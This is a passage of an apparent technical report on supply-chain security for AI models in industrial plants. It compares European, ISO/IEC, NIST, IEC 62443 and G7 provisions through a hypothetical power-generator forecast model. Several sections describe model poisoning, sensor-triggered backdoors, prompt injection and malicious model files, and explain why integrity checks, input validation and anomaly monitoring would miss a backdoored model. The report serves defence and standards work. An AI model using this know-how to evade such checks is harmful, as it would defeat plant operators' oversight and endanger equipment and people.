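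The CEN-CENELEC draft may also be more specific than ETSI about testing. It has clauses on testing resistance to poisoning, on how much to assume an attacker knows, and on acceptance criteria. CEN-CENELEC state that it provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate. However, if a technique is not "reasonably attainable", the provider can use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. The protection this leaves will depend on how critically somebody reads the justification.

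CEN-CENELEC leave conventional cybersecurity out of the scope of their draft standard. They expect providers to use it alongside other standards that cover ordinary software and infrastructure. This avoids rewriting decades of existing work, but it excludes the attacks with the best public evidence. The attacks on LiteLLM were conventional, even though the package serves AI developers. Malicious code in a saved model file is harder to classify, because the file is an AI component but the code in it is ordinary malware.

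The vendor could therefore have excellent defences against poisoned models and still send malware to the power company through a software library. If a vendor claims to conform to the finished standard, the buyer should ask which standard the vendor follows for the rest of its software.

On 7 May 2026, the draft went out for enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies collect comments. Lithuania's page for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) gives 14 July as the closing date for comments there, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives 30 July for Denmark. CEN-CENELEC do not appear to have announced the result. Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official site on quality and standards, lists the document as still under development. When the enquiry opened, CEN-CENELEC planned to publish the standard on 12 January 2027.

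A second, formal vote normally follows the enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure for AI standards that lets CEN and CENELEC skip this vote if the enquiry is positive and address the comments in the next version. If they do this for prEN 18282, the first edition could contain weaknesses that reviewers already pointed out. The Lithuanian page still lists a formal vote among the later stages.

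EN 18286, a related standard on quality management, is further along. Danish Standards reports that it passed a formal vote, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the date it took effect as a harmonised standard.

### ISO's guidance and its management standard

ISO and IEC published their own document on threats to AI systems, ISO/IEC 27090, on 14 October 2026. It is intended to help organisations understand the consequences of AI-specific threats and how to detect and mitigate them (ISO/IEC, 2026). It offers guidance, so the power company has less to enforce against a vendor than it does with ETSI's requirements.

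ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a page on a website about ISO's security standards, reports that the document of that name covers at least a dozen types of attack. It spends about a page on each, describing the attack, its possible effects on the organisation, and how to detect and mitigate it. The attacks include data and model poisoning, model theft, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that a language model reads. One annex maps attacks to the stages of a system's life and the assets at risk. Another covers federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without sharing their raw data.

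ISO27001security criticises the document for concentrating on deliberate attacks by capable outsiders and largely ignoring accidents, design flaws and insiders. These omissions are serious for a plant, because a careless data export or a faulty update can spoil a model without any attacker.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, deals with suppliers more directly. It is a management-system standard, so it covers how an organisation runs its AI work and does not set technical requirements for a particular model. One of its controls covers dividing responsibilities between the organisation, its partners, suppliers, customers and other third parties. Another requires a process to ensure that what the organisation gets from suppliers fits its own approach to responsible AI. A third covers recording the provenance of data, meaning where it came from and what has happened to it since. An organisation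 can leave out a control if it justifies the omission.

Auditors can certify an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001. If the vendor held a certificate, the power company would know that an auditor had examined how the vendor manages AI, which may include how it chooses suppliers. The certificate would not show that the vendor had examined this model carefully, or that the model was free of backdoors.

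### Government guidance and the NIST drafts

The eight-country guidance on AI supply chains covers more of the chain than either ISO/IEC document or the European draft. For each risk to the five classes of component, NCSC-NZ and its partners give a question that a buyer could ask a vendor, such as "How do you verify that a saved model is not compromised?" In a March 2026 revision, the agencies added advice on quarantining data and testing model performance, according to their summary of the changes.

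Quarantine means keeping outside data on isolated machines until it has passed a set of tests. This is a good way to catch malware and obvious errors in the maintenance records that other plants send to the vendor. Clarke and colleagues' experiments suggest that quarantine is not enough to stop poisoning, so the vendor should test the model again after combining the batches. NCSC-NZ and its partners also warn that comparing a model's results with a reference dataset is useless if someone has corrupted the reference data too.

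The agencies also suggest training several models on different datasets, or on different parts of one dataset, and comparing their results. The vendor could train several models, each without one plant's records. If leaving out one plant changes the forecasts sharply, the vendor would have reason to check that plant's records. If the records contain a backdoor attack, the models would differ only on readings that contain the trigger, so comparing them on ordinary test data might show nothing. Running two models side by side in the plant could help more, because their forecasts might differ when the trigger appears. The agencies acknowledge that these methods take extra resources and may not be practical where the risk is low.

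To help manage the vendor's updates, a firm can also keep a registry of the model versions it has tested and approved, and refuse to run any others. It can write security terms into the contract, such as limits on the supplier's use of its data for training, a right to audit, and requirements for continuity of service. All of this is voluntary, and the agencies let each organisation decide which measures to prioritise.

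NIST has two relevant projects, both unfinished. The *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) adapts NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework lists security outcomes under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. For each outcome, the draft profile gives considerations for securing AI components, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. It also proposes a priority from 1 to 3 for each, as the lawyers Farmer and Abutouq explain.

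NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile covers supply-chain security, among other subjects, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. Its examples of AI that needs protection include systems that power grids use to balance loads, according to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*. Because the profile is based on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a utility that already organises its security around the framework could add AI to its existing programme. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) records that participants at a January workshop raised the need for consistent terms and worked examples, and discussed how to keep the profile stable over time. The comment period closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST held three further working sessions in April and May.

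The other project is a set of control overlays, each of which adapts controls from SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls, to a particular use. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned uses: generative assistants, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and AI development. The predictive AI overlay suits the generator's failure forecasts, and the one for developers suits the vendor. NIST released an annotated outline of the predictive overlay in January 2026, but its project page lists no full draft of any overlay.

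The project's name changed on 20 October 2026, after an executive order of 29 September required US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI". The profile has a new name too, but NIST did not alter documents it had already issued, so its *Cyber SI Profile* page links to a draft called the Cyber AI Profile. The new term covers the same systems as the old one, including small programs such as those that predict pump failures. A buyer searching for American guidance needs to use both terms.

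### Coverage and gaps

The table compares the documents on eight concerns. "Yes" means a document deals with the concern directly, and "partly" means it deals with only one aspect. "No" means the concern is missing from the provisions or, for a document that is sold, from its public outline. The NIST column combines the profile, the framework it is based on and the planned overlays.

| Concern | ETSI EN 304 223 | prEN 18282 (draft) | ISO/IEC 27090 | ISO/IEC 42001 | March 2026 guidance | NIST (drafts) |
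|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party models | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data provenance | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Software dependencies | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Hosted services | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent tools | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Updates | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Supplier failure | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
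| Dependence shared by many firms | No | No | No | No | No | No |

Every document at least partly covers third-party models and the data behind them, but they treat these subjects differently. ISO/IEC 27090 describes how an attacker might poison a model, whereas ETSI requires firms to investigate the model and test it again. A vendor could therefore know ISO/IEC 27090 thoroughly without having done anything ETSI requires.

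Software packages and hosted services are covered well in documents that don't focus on AI-specific attacks. This division makes sense to specialists but could mislead a buyer. The power company might assume that an "AI cybersecurity" standard covers everything in an AI product, including the libraries and the cloud service. It also needs at least one document on ordinary software security, and for equipment in the plant it would look to IEC 62443, the main series of standards for industrial control system security.

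An agent tool is a program or service that an AI agent can use, for example to search a database or place an order. Suppose the power company's head office has an agent that reads the generator's failure forecasts and orders spare parts. ETSI's rule on permissions would limit what the agent can do in the purchasing system. The ISO/IEC guidance and the European draft both cover prompt injection, which an attacker could attempt by hiding instructions in a supplier's catalogue. But these provisions do not cover how to choose a tool or what to do when its provider changes it. NIST plans two overlays on agents, and government agencies issued separate joint guidance on agents in May 2026.

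The documents offer little guidance on supplier failure. If the vendor went bankrupt, the generator's model would probably keep running on its server, but nobody would retrain it as the machine aged, and its forecasts would slowly get worse. ETSI requires Developers to have contingency plans for when they cannot provide updates, but such a plan is of little use if the Developer no longer exists. NCSC-NZ and its partners mention continuity requirements as one possible contract term, without suggesting what to include. NIST's framework has an outcome on planning for the end of a supplier relationship. A buyer could ask the vendor to deposit the model, its code and the training records with a third party, but ETSI does not require this and the agencies do not suggest it.

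The largest gap concerns dependence that many firms share. ETSI's duties apply to each firm and its own suppliers. ETSI would require each owner of the forty power stations that share a vendor to investigate that vendor, re-run the evaluations and keep an inventory. Each owner might reasonably conclude that the vendor is a good choice. But no owner has to find out how many others have chosen the same vendor, and the vendor doesn't have to tell them or a regulator. All forty owners could therefore comply in full and still lose their failure warnings in the same week.

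## How do industrial control standards treat AI components?

The ISA99 committee of the International Society of Automation (ISA), a professional association, develops the ISA/IEC 62443 series on industrial control security, and the IEC reviews and adopts the texts at the same time (ISA, 2025). Most of the requirements concern who can reach or change a component and how to contain a break-in. They work well for the server that runs the generator's model, but they are of little use for checking whether the model's forecasts are right.

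### Who each part binds

A firm must follow a part of the series if a contract or law requires it to, or if the firm claims to conform to that part.

| Part | Who has the duties | Subject | In the generator example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-1 | Asset owners, including operators | A security programme for a working plant | Power company |
| 2-4 | Service providers | Security during integration and maintenance | Integrator, and the vendor when it maintains the product |
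| 3-3 | Suppliers and integrators of whole systems | Technical requirements for a control system | Integrator |
| 4-1 | Developers and maintainers of products | A secure development process | Equipment vendor |
| 4-2 | Suppliers of components | Technical requirements for a component | Equipment vendor |

The firm that trained the model and posted it online does not appear in the last column. It could follow part 4-1 voluntarily, but it has little reason to, since it doesn't sell industrial products. The series therefore affects that firm's model only through the vendor.

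ISA wrote the 2024 edition of part 2-1 so that each asset owner can choose how to reduce its risks to a tolerable level. Eric Cosman, co-chair of ISA99, argued that a fixed set of mandatory practices could be too expensive for one plant and too weak for another. Part 2-4 is also flexible. According to Singapore Standards' *Draft SS IEC 62443-2-4:2026* (2026), an industry can draw up a "profile" that selects only some of the requirements. This flexibility can leave a new kind of risk unaddressed. If the power company's risk assessment omits poisoned models, its security programme will probably omit them too.

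### Security levels

Parts 3-3 and 4-2 divide their technical requirements into seven groups: identification and authentication, control of use, system integrity, data confidentiality, restricted data flow, timely response to events, and availability of resources. A component has a separate security level for each group. The descriptions below come from a draft European amendment to part 4-2, CENELEC's *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026).

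| Level | The misuse it guards against |
|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental misuse |
| 2 | Simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation |
| 3 | Sophisticated means, moderate resources, knowledge of control systems and moderate motivation |
| 4 | Sophisticated means, extensive resources, knowledge of control systems and high motivation |

The owner sets a target level for each area of the plant, then looks for components that can meet it. The level determines whether a component must check AI updates before installing them. A level 1 component only has to be able to receive updates. From level 2, it must also check that each update came from the right source and that nobody has altered it.

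The levels do not fit model poisoning well. They are based on the effort an attacker puts into misusing the component, but someone can poison a model in a public repository without touching the component. That attack may need only modest resources, and if the vendor had signed the poisoned model, a level 4 product would accept it as readily as a level 2 product.

### Third-party components and updates

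Part 4-1 of IEC 62443 already requires developers to have a process for identifying their third-party providers and assessing the risks they bring, according to ONEKEY's *Tackling Software Supply Chain Risks with IEC 62443 and SBOM*. ONEKEY, which sells security tools, counts three of the part's eight practices as relevant to the supply chain.

CENELEC is amending parts 4-1 and 4-2 to support the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. *EN IEC 62443-4-1:2018/prAA:2026* (2026) covers the development process, and the part 4-2 draft covers components. The enquiry on both drafts closed on 5 June 2026, and CENELEC forecasts publication in August 2027. According to BSI, the British standards body, the change to part 4-1 will apply only in Europe because the drafters do not plan to offer it to the IEC. A vendor that sells worldwide may have to work with two versions of part 4-1.

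The draft of part 4-1 adds a practice on managing security risk throughout a product's life. It defines a third-party component as any product component that an outside supplier develops and maintains, including one made to order. Developers must test, document and deliver security updates, and their update process must keep third-party libraries current before a release. Keeping libraries current is generally good advice, but developers who install every new version immediately are the most exposed to malicious releases like those of LiteLLM.

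Neither draft has an entry for AI, machine learning or training data in its contents list, definitions or abbreviations, so a vendor has to decide where each part of its AI system fits. The pre-trained model can reasonably count as a third-party software component. The pooled maintenance records probably cannot, because CENELEC defines a component as hardware or software, and the records were used only to train the model and are not in the product. The vendor could therefore check every library carefully under part 4-1 without examining the plants that supplied its data.

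### The generator in zones and conduits

Part 3-3 requires engineers to divide a system into zones, which are groups of assets with common security requirements. The zones communicate through channels called conduits, as Cisco's *ISA/IEC-62443-3-3* explains. Engineers decide on the zones after assessing risk with the method in part 3-2. The layout below is a hypothetical but plausible choice for a power company.

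| Zone | What it contains | What it exchanges with other zones |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Devices that stop the generator if it spins too fast or vibrates too much | Sends its status to the control zone and takes no commands from the monitoring server |
| Control | Generator controller and operator screens | Sends readings to site operations |
| Site operations | Historian and the monitoring server with the model | Receives readings and sends forecasts to maintenance staff |
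| Buffer | A server that holds files on their way in or out | Passes readings to the vendor and holds new models for checking |
| Vendor's cloud (outside the plant) | Retraining and update services | Receives readings and supplies new models |

If malware in a software library got onto the monitoring server, it could read the historian and falsify forecasts. It would have trouble reaching the generator's controller, though, because the conduit between the two zones carries readings in only one direction. This protection doesn't depend on how the malware got in, so zones are useful against supply-chain attacks that nobody has foreseen.

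Zones don't protect the plant from a wrong forecast. If a backdoored model reports that a failing generator is healthy, a conduit would normally let the report through, because it has the right format, comes from the right server and goes to its intended recipients.

### A model retrained after certification

Suppose an assessor certifies the monitoring product, and a month later the vendor sends out a model retrained on new records. The product may now give different forecasts from the same readings, even though its code hasn't changed. CENELEC describes security updates as "code changes", and retraining usually doesn't fix a security flaw, so the vendor could argue that the duties to test and document security updates do not apply.

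Part 4-2 may still cover the new model, either as a software update or as "other information" stored on the component. If the model is an update, a component at level 2 or above must check its source and integrity before installing it. If it is stored information, the component must check its integrity from level 1 and its source from level 2. However, the checks on stored information apply only where it has integrity or authenticity requirements, and CENELEC expects suppliers to list and justify any items that need no integrity check. A sensible vendor would apply these checks to the model's weights, but the buyer should ask whether the vendor does.

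Either check would confirm only that the plant has the file the vendor sent, not that the retrained model still recognises bearing wear.

The timing of updates is easier to control. From level 2, CENELEC requires a component to support automatic loading, notification of new versions, or installation on request or on a schedule. A product needs only one of these, so the power company should insist on one that installs updates on request. CENELEC also recommends, but does not require, that a component be able to return automatically to an earlier version if an update fails. A retrained model that forecasts poorly would probably not count as a failed update, because it would install and run normally.

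### A cloud link across zones

In a white paper on connected industrial devices, ISA noted that the series did not define the role of a cloud provider, which combines parts of the roles of product supplier, service provider and asset owner. The vendor in the example plays all three roles, since it makes the monitoring product, maintains it, and operates the servers that retrain the model. Naming one part of the series in the power company's contract would therefore not cover everything the vendor does.

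IEC (2025), a newer specification meant to inform later revisions, links the problems of connected devices to existing parts of the series and identifies a need for virtual as well as physical zones. A change is overdue because even a small vibration sensor can now connect directly to the cloud and bypass the plant's higher levels, as AWS (Amazon's cloud business) points out. If the vendor fitted such a sensor to the generator, its readings would not pass through the buffer zone, and the power company's zone diagram would be wrong.

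ISA's *Cloud Computing in OT Environments* advises against using the cloud for real-time functions but describes benefits for analytics. The generator's forecasts fall under analytics. They look 30 days ahead, so losing the cloud for a day would do little harm, whereas a controller that relied on the same connection could fail within seconds.

### Behaviour that comes from data

Part 4-1 requires developers to follow secure coding rules and review their work. These practices can uncover a mistake in the program that runs the model. But the forecasts depend mainly on the model's weights, and a reviewer can't find a backdoor by reading the weights.

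Two of the technical requirements in part 4-2 have a similar limit. Components have to validate their inputs, for example by rejecting values outside the permitted range. In the aircraft-engine study, a single low temperature-sensor reading triggered the backdoor. If a trigger like this lies within the sensor's permitted range, validation will not reject it.

Components connected to the physical process must also put their outputs into a predetermined state if an attack prevents normal operation. They can switch an output off, hold it at the last good value or set it to a fixed value. With a backdoored model, the software keeps running and the forecasts arrive on time, so the component detects nothing wrong and never switches to the predetermined state.

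The series deals better with malicious code in a model file. CENELEC defines "mobile code" as code from an external source that can run without the recipient explicitly installing it, and its examples include serialised Java objects. A model saved in Python's pickle format seems to fit this definition, since loading it can run code. If so, the component must be able to control who can transfer such files and check their integrity before running them. From level 2, it must also be able to check their source. These checks would stop an attacker who swapped the file on its way to the plant, but not one who corrupted it before the vendor signed it.

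Part 4-2 also has protections for a plant that gives AI more control. At level 3, a component must let a supervisor manually override automatic functions for a set time or sequence of events. At level 4, it must support approval by two parties for actions that could seriously affect essential functions, such as changing a set point (a target value like temperature or speed) in a critical process. Two-party approval would be a sensible safeguard for an AI system that adjusts set points, but an owner who buys level 3 components may not get it.

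### ISA's position on industrial AI

ISA's November 2025 position paper, *Industrial AI and Its Impact on Automation*, describes AI as "immature and poorly understood", with no well-established system for assuring its quality and a lack of clear standards. ISA is the main developer of the 62443 series, which the paper recommends as a framework for dealing with current and future vulnerabilities.

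ISA lists data poisoning and prompt injection among the new forms of attack. It also warns that AI services are concentrated in a few large companies, and that depending on them creates single points of failure. But the paper contains no requirements, and it calls for "comprehensive standards" without giving a timetable or outlining what they should include. A month later, ISA (2025) announced a technical report, part 2-2, on how owners should develop, validate and operate their security protections in general.

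### What the joint guidance tells owners to demand

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners is more specific about AI in plants. It urges owners to demand information and control from vendors, mainly through contracts.

| Demand | What it could mean for the generator |
|---|---|
| Explicit details of AI features | The vendor discloses that the product contains a model and explains what it forecasts |
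| How the vendor embeds AI, and where it hosts the models | The power company learns about the downloaded model and the retraining service |
| Notice of signs that the AI can give improper advice or act inappropriately | The vendor warns all its customers if the model misses a type of bearing wear |
| Operation on site or without a constant connection | Forecasts continue when the link to the vendor's cloud is down |
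| Conditions for switching AI features on and off, under the operator's control | Staff can turn off the forecasts and keep using the vibration displays |

The demand for notice of bad advice is an important addition to the AI standards. ETSI requires Developers to tell Operators about security updates and threats they cannot resolve, but a model can be dangerously wrong without any attack. If forty power stations share a model, staff at one may discover a weakness months before the other stations encounter it. If they report the problem and the vendor investigates it, a notice from the vendor could prevent further failures.

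Whether vendors meet these demands depends on the buyer's bargaining power. A large utility can refuse to buy a product without an off switch, while a small one may have only one vendor that can service its generator. The guidance is voluntary, so vendors can refuse the demands without breaking any rule.

### Keeping the AI at a distance

CISA and its partners prefer that the plant push data out to the AI system rather than give the system standing access to the OT network. The historian could copy vibration and temperature readings to the buffer zone, where the vendor would collect them. For data that must reach business networks, the agencies recommend one-way transfers and storage areas that keep an audit record. An attacker who took over the vendor's cloud could then steal readings but would have no open connection into the plant.

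New models still have to move in the other direction. The agencies advise owners to send any new connection through the plant's existing access controls and to test AI systems outside production first. Early tests can be simple, but later ones should use realistic equipment, including physical hardware, before the system goes into production for further testing. The power company could follow these steps for each retrained model, but this would be expensive if the vendor released a new version every week.

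### Falling back to conventional control

The agencies want every AI-enabled process to be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation. Owners should set thresholds for switching back, such as a minimum level of performance, and decide in advance how to bypass or replace the AI. They should also limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, since problems can escalate before operators notice them.

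For a predictive maintenance system that can only read plant data, the agencies suggest logging all inputs and outputs and using statistical methods to flag unusual predictions. This would catch a model that suddenly forecast ten failures in a week. It would probably miss a backdoor that makes the model forecast "healthy", since that is the most common forecast. Performance thresholds would probably miss it too, because the model performs well until the trigger appears. The power company should therefore run its ordinary vibration alarms all the time, not only when the AI visibly fails.

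False alarms can also undermine the system. The agencies advise owners to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real failures. Suppose a generator fails once in five years, and the model makes one forecast a day with a 1% chance of a false alarm. Over five years, the model would make about 1,825 forecasts and raise about 18 false alarms for one real failure. After investigating so many false alarms, staff may be slower to investigate the next alarm.

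Staff at a plant that relies on AI for years may also lose the skills to run it without AI. The agencies recommend training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as separate temperature sensors or their own senses. For example, an experienced engineer can hear a failing bearing, and no supplier can corrupt that check, but it works only if the company still has engineers inspect the machines in person.

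### The warning about language models

CISA and its partners say that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. They worry that a language model could invent a plausible but false answer and lead operators into unsafe conditions. They also note that developers usually build randomness into these models, so the same input can produce different answers, and that the reasons behind an answer are hard to audit.

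More accurate models would weaken the first concern more than the others. A safety engineer needs evidence of how often a system fails dangerously, including in rare situations, and a good average score does not provide it. The warning does not rule out using a language model to summarise maintenance records at head office. But if staff rely on the summary to decide whether a generator is safe to restart, the model has become an unplanned part of a safety decision.

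### How functional safety limits the damage

IEC 61508 is the main general standard for functional safety, which concerns equipment that has to act correctly to prevent harm, such as a trip that shuts down a generator when vibration gets too high. A trip with its own sensors and simple logic works without the AI model. If a poisoned model hides a worn bearing, vibration rises until the trip stops the generator. The company loses electricity production and may have to replace the bearing, but the generator should not break apart.

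The model can still affect safety by changing how often the plant needs the trip. For a safety device that rarely has to act, engineers estimate the rate of dangerous events as

$$H = D \times P$$

where $D$ is how often the dangerous condition arises and $P$ is the probability that the device fails when needed. Suppose dangerous vibration occurs once in ten years and the trip fails one time in 100. A dangerous event then happens about once in 1,000 years. If a compromised model hides so much wear that dangerous vibration occurs every year, the figure becomes once in 100 years. The trip is as reliable as before, but the plant has become ten times more dangerous.

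This estimate assumes that the model and the trip are independent. The power company could undermine that assumption by feeding both from the same sensors or by letting software on the monitoring server change the trip's limits. It could also weaken it gradually, for example by inspecting and testing the trip less often because the forecasts have been good.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, distinguishes between AI that performs a safety function, AI that can affect safety only indirectly, and AI that is separate enough to have no effect on safety. The generator's model belongs to the second group because its forecasts influence when the company repairs the machine. As a technical report, TR 5469 contains no requirements, but ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, the TS 22440 series, which is intended to add them.

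Safety trips protect people and machines by shutting equipment down, but they do not keep the electricity on. A faulty update to a shared model could trip several generators, and the grid would lose their output even if every trip worked correctly.

### The gap between AI and industrial standards

CISA and its partners judged that international AI standards were broadly designed for IT, and listed a lack of AI standards for OT as a challenge. Still, the AI and industrial standards complement each other in some places. ETSI requires developers to publish hashes for the model components they share, and part 4-2 of the 62443 series requires components to check files and updates. The European draft on AI cybersecurity leaves conventional security to other standards, and the 62443 series could cover much of it in a plant.

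The most serious gap concerns changes to a model. Under part 4-2, the monitoring server can confirm that a retrained model came from the vendor. ETSI recommends that the vendor treat a major update as a new model and test it again, but it doesn't require this or specify which equipment failures to test for. A vendor could follow both standards and still send out a correctly signed model that no longer detects the fault the power company is most concerned about.

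Responsibility is also unclear when the power company's own analysts retrain the model. Under ETSI's definitions, the company becomes a Developer. Part 4-1 covers whoever develops or maintains a product but excludes its users, and the company could plausibly claim to be in either group. The vendor might then refuse to support the altered model while the company assumes the vendor's development process still covers it.

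The power company can close part of this gap now by contractually requiring the vendor to treat every retrained model as an update under part 4-2 and to test it on a fixed set of recorded failures before release. The company should withhold some of those recordings so the vendor cannot tune the model to pass. More broadly, ISA99 and the IEC could write the same requirements into the 62443 series and list model weights among the items that always need integrity checks. They could do this without a reliable way to detect backdoors, and it would help against faulty updates and careless retraining.

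## How can a buyer check what is inside an AI system?

A contract can require the vendor to test each retrained model, but the power company also needs to know what the vendor has delivered. An inventory lists the models, data, software and services in a product, so the company can check whether it uses a component reported as compromised. An integrity check confirms that a file is exactly what a particular supplier released, but neither it nor the inventory shows whether the model's forecasts are right.

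### The G7's minimum elements

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, like the ingredients list on a food label. An SBOM for AI, also known as an AIBOM, covers models and datasets as well. On 12 May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published 50 minimum elements for an AIBOM. They fill in the outline in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence*, which the group published in June 2025. The elements are voluntary and fall into seven clusters.

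| Cluster | Elements | What it contains | What a buyer can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who wrote the record, when and with which tool, and how components relate | Judge whether the record is current, and follow the links from product to component |
| System | 9 | Name, version, components, data flows and intended use | See which outside services the product contacts and what happens to plant data |
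| Models | 13 | Producer, version, hash, training, limitations and lineage (the models it descends from) | Find out which base model is inside, and check the file |
| Datasets | 10 | Origin, processing, labelling, sensitivity and hash | Trace a corrupted batch of records to the models that learned from it |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Supporting software, and a link to a hardware list | Compare libraries and firmware with reports of new flaws |
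| Security | 4 | Security controls, certificates, security policy and links to known vulnerabilities | See which protections the vendor claims and where it reports problems |
| Performance | 2 | Security test results, and operating figures such as uptime | Compare products, and set expectations for reliability |

The performance cluster includes operating figures such as uptime and response time, but not the share of real failures that a model catches, which matters in a plant. A buyer who wants that number should ask for it under the model's known limitations.

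The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group also considered an element for how much an AI system can decide on its own, but left it out. An asset owner should ask for this information too, because a model that can change a set point needs much stricter precautions than one that only gives advice.

### What an ordinary SBOM can leave out

In July 2026, CISA and 17 other agencies updated the general list of what suppliers should record about any software, including AI. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) has 17 data fields, nine about the record itself and eight about each component, such as its name, version, producer and hash. It also has six practices for suppliers, such as issuing a new SBOM with every release and stating whether a missing entry is unknown to them or deliberately withheld.

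The G7 elements supplement this general list. The two overlap heavily but define a dependency differently. CISA counts a component as a dependency if another component needs it to operate. The vendor's retrained model has its own complete set of weights, so it no longer needs the model the vendor downloaded, and the vendor could leave the downloaded model out of an ordinary SBOM. The G7 definition also covers a component that is "largely derived from" another, which describes the retrained model well.

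CISA also allows suppliers to leave out files that contain no code, and a vendor could argue that these include model weights. It asks for a single producer per component, whereas the G7 elements allow several. The G7 approach suits the generator's model, which one firm pre-trained and another adapted.

The two dominant file formats are SPDX, an ISO/IEC standard since 2021, and CycloneDX, a standard of the industry body Ecma International. People and machines can read both, and both have begun to include fields for AI. The G7 agencies left implementation details out of scope, so two vendors could record the same fact in different fields, and a buyer's software might find only one of them. A contract should therefore specify the format and the field for the base model's name.

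### A record for the generator

This invented record covers only some of the 50 elements.

| Cluster | Element | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Author, version and date | Example Vendor; 1.3; 2 November 2026 |
| Metadata | Data format | CycloneDX |
| Metadata | Dependency relationship | Generator Monitor includes failure-model 7, which is largely derived from timeseries-base 1.1 |
| System | Name and version | Generator Monitor 4.2 |
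| System | Data flow | Historian to monitoring server to maintenance staff; readings also go to the vendor's cloud |
| Models | Name and producers | failure-model 7; Example Lab (pre-training) and Example Vendor (fine-tuning) |
| Models | Hash | SHA-256, 4b1e… |
| Models | Lineage | timeseries-base 1.1, SHA-256 c07a… |
| Datasets | Provenance | Vibration, temperature and maintenance records from 40 plants, in batches P01 to P40 |
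| Datasets | Provenance of the base model's data | Unknown |
| Infrastructure | Software | Exact versions of 63 libraries |
| Security | Vulnerability referencing | Link to the vendor's security notices |

The "unknown" entry is useful because it shows the power company that nobody in its supply chain can say what the base model was trained on. That is a reason to test the product more thoroughly or choose another one.

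### Tracing a compromised base model

Suppose Example Lab announces that someone poisoned timeseries-base 1.1. All the firms in the supply chain can look for affected plants, but each has different information.

| Who | What it can search | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Example Lab | Download logs | Some of the accounts that took the file, but not the products that contain it |
| Vendor | Its own records and customer list | Every affected version, and all forty plants that run one |
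| Integrator | Records for the systems it installed | The affected plants among its customers |
| Power company | Records from all its suppliers | Its own affected generators |

If the vendor has a record like the one above for every version, the search should take minutes, and all forty plants could have a warning the same day. If the power company has loaded the record into its own inventory software, it doesn't need to wait for the vendor. Without a record, the company would have to ask every supplier whose product might contain the model. That could take weeks, and some suppliers may not know the answer.

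These times are estimates. CISA writes that SBOMs significantly improve response times, and the French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, makes a similar claim in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026). Neither agency gives measurements.

The search needs the lineage entry because fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so failure-model 7 has a different hash from timeseries-base 1.1. If the power company scanned its servers for the poisoned file's hash, it would find nothing. Likewise, if Example Lab had adapted an earlier model without recording it, news that the earlier model was compromised would never reach the power company.

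The search can also fail if an entry is vague. The G7 elements let a vendor fill in some fields with a link to documentation, which a person can read but inventory software may not be able to search. The vendor should therefore record the base model as a dependency and also describe it in text.

After the warning, the vendor could publish a security advisory in a machine-readable format such as VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange), stating whether each of its products is affected. For ordinary software, the advisory often saves customers work, because the vendor may be able to show that its product never runs the flawed code. It is harder to show that a product built on a poisoned model is unaffected, because retraining may weaken a backdoor without removing it.

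The power company could switch that day from the forecasts to its ordinary vibration alarms while the vendor prepares a clean model. An inventory helps less against malware that acts immediately. After one of the attacks on LiteLLM, the attacker was trying stolen credentials within hours, so even a same-day search could have come too late.

### Hashing and signing a model

A buyer can compare a downloaded model's hash with the one its publisher announced. *Caleta* (2026), a paper on running language models locally, points out that this check is only as secure as the way the buyer obtained the publisher's hash. An attacker who can replace a model on a download page can often replace the hash next to it.

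A digital signature solves this problem by linking the hash to an identity. The signer uses a private key that only it holds, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a signature format for AI models from the Open Source Security Foundation. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group hosted by OASIS, recommends this format and explains the process in CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). For the generator's model, it would work as follows:

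1. The vendor's software computes a hash for each file in the model package, including the weights and configuration files.
2. It lists the hashes in a single document, the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the signature in a separate file, which the vendor delivers with the model.
4. The power company's software checks that the signer is one the company has decided to trust, and that the signature is valid.
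5. It computes the hashes again from the files it received and compares each one with the manifest. If any differs, the check fails.

Signing one manifest for the whole package stops an attacker from combining genuine weights with an altered configuration file. Keeping the signature separate lets the method work with any model format.

CoSAI advises buyers to check a model immediately after downloading it and, ideally, again just before loading it into memory. In the plant, that could mean one check on the server in the buffer zone and another on the monitoring server. The second check would detect whether an attacker had altered the file inside the plant.

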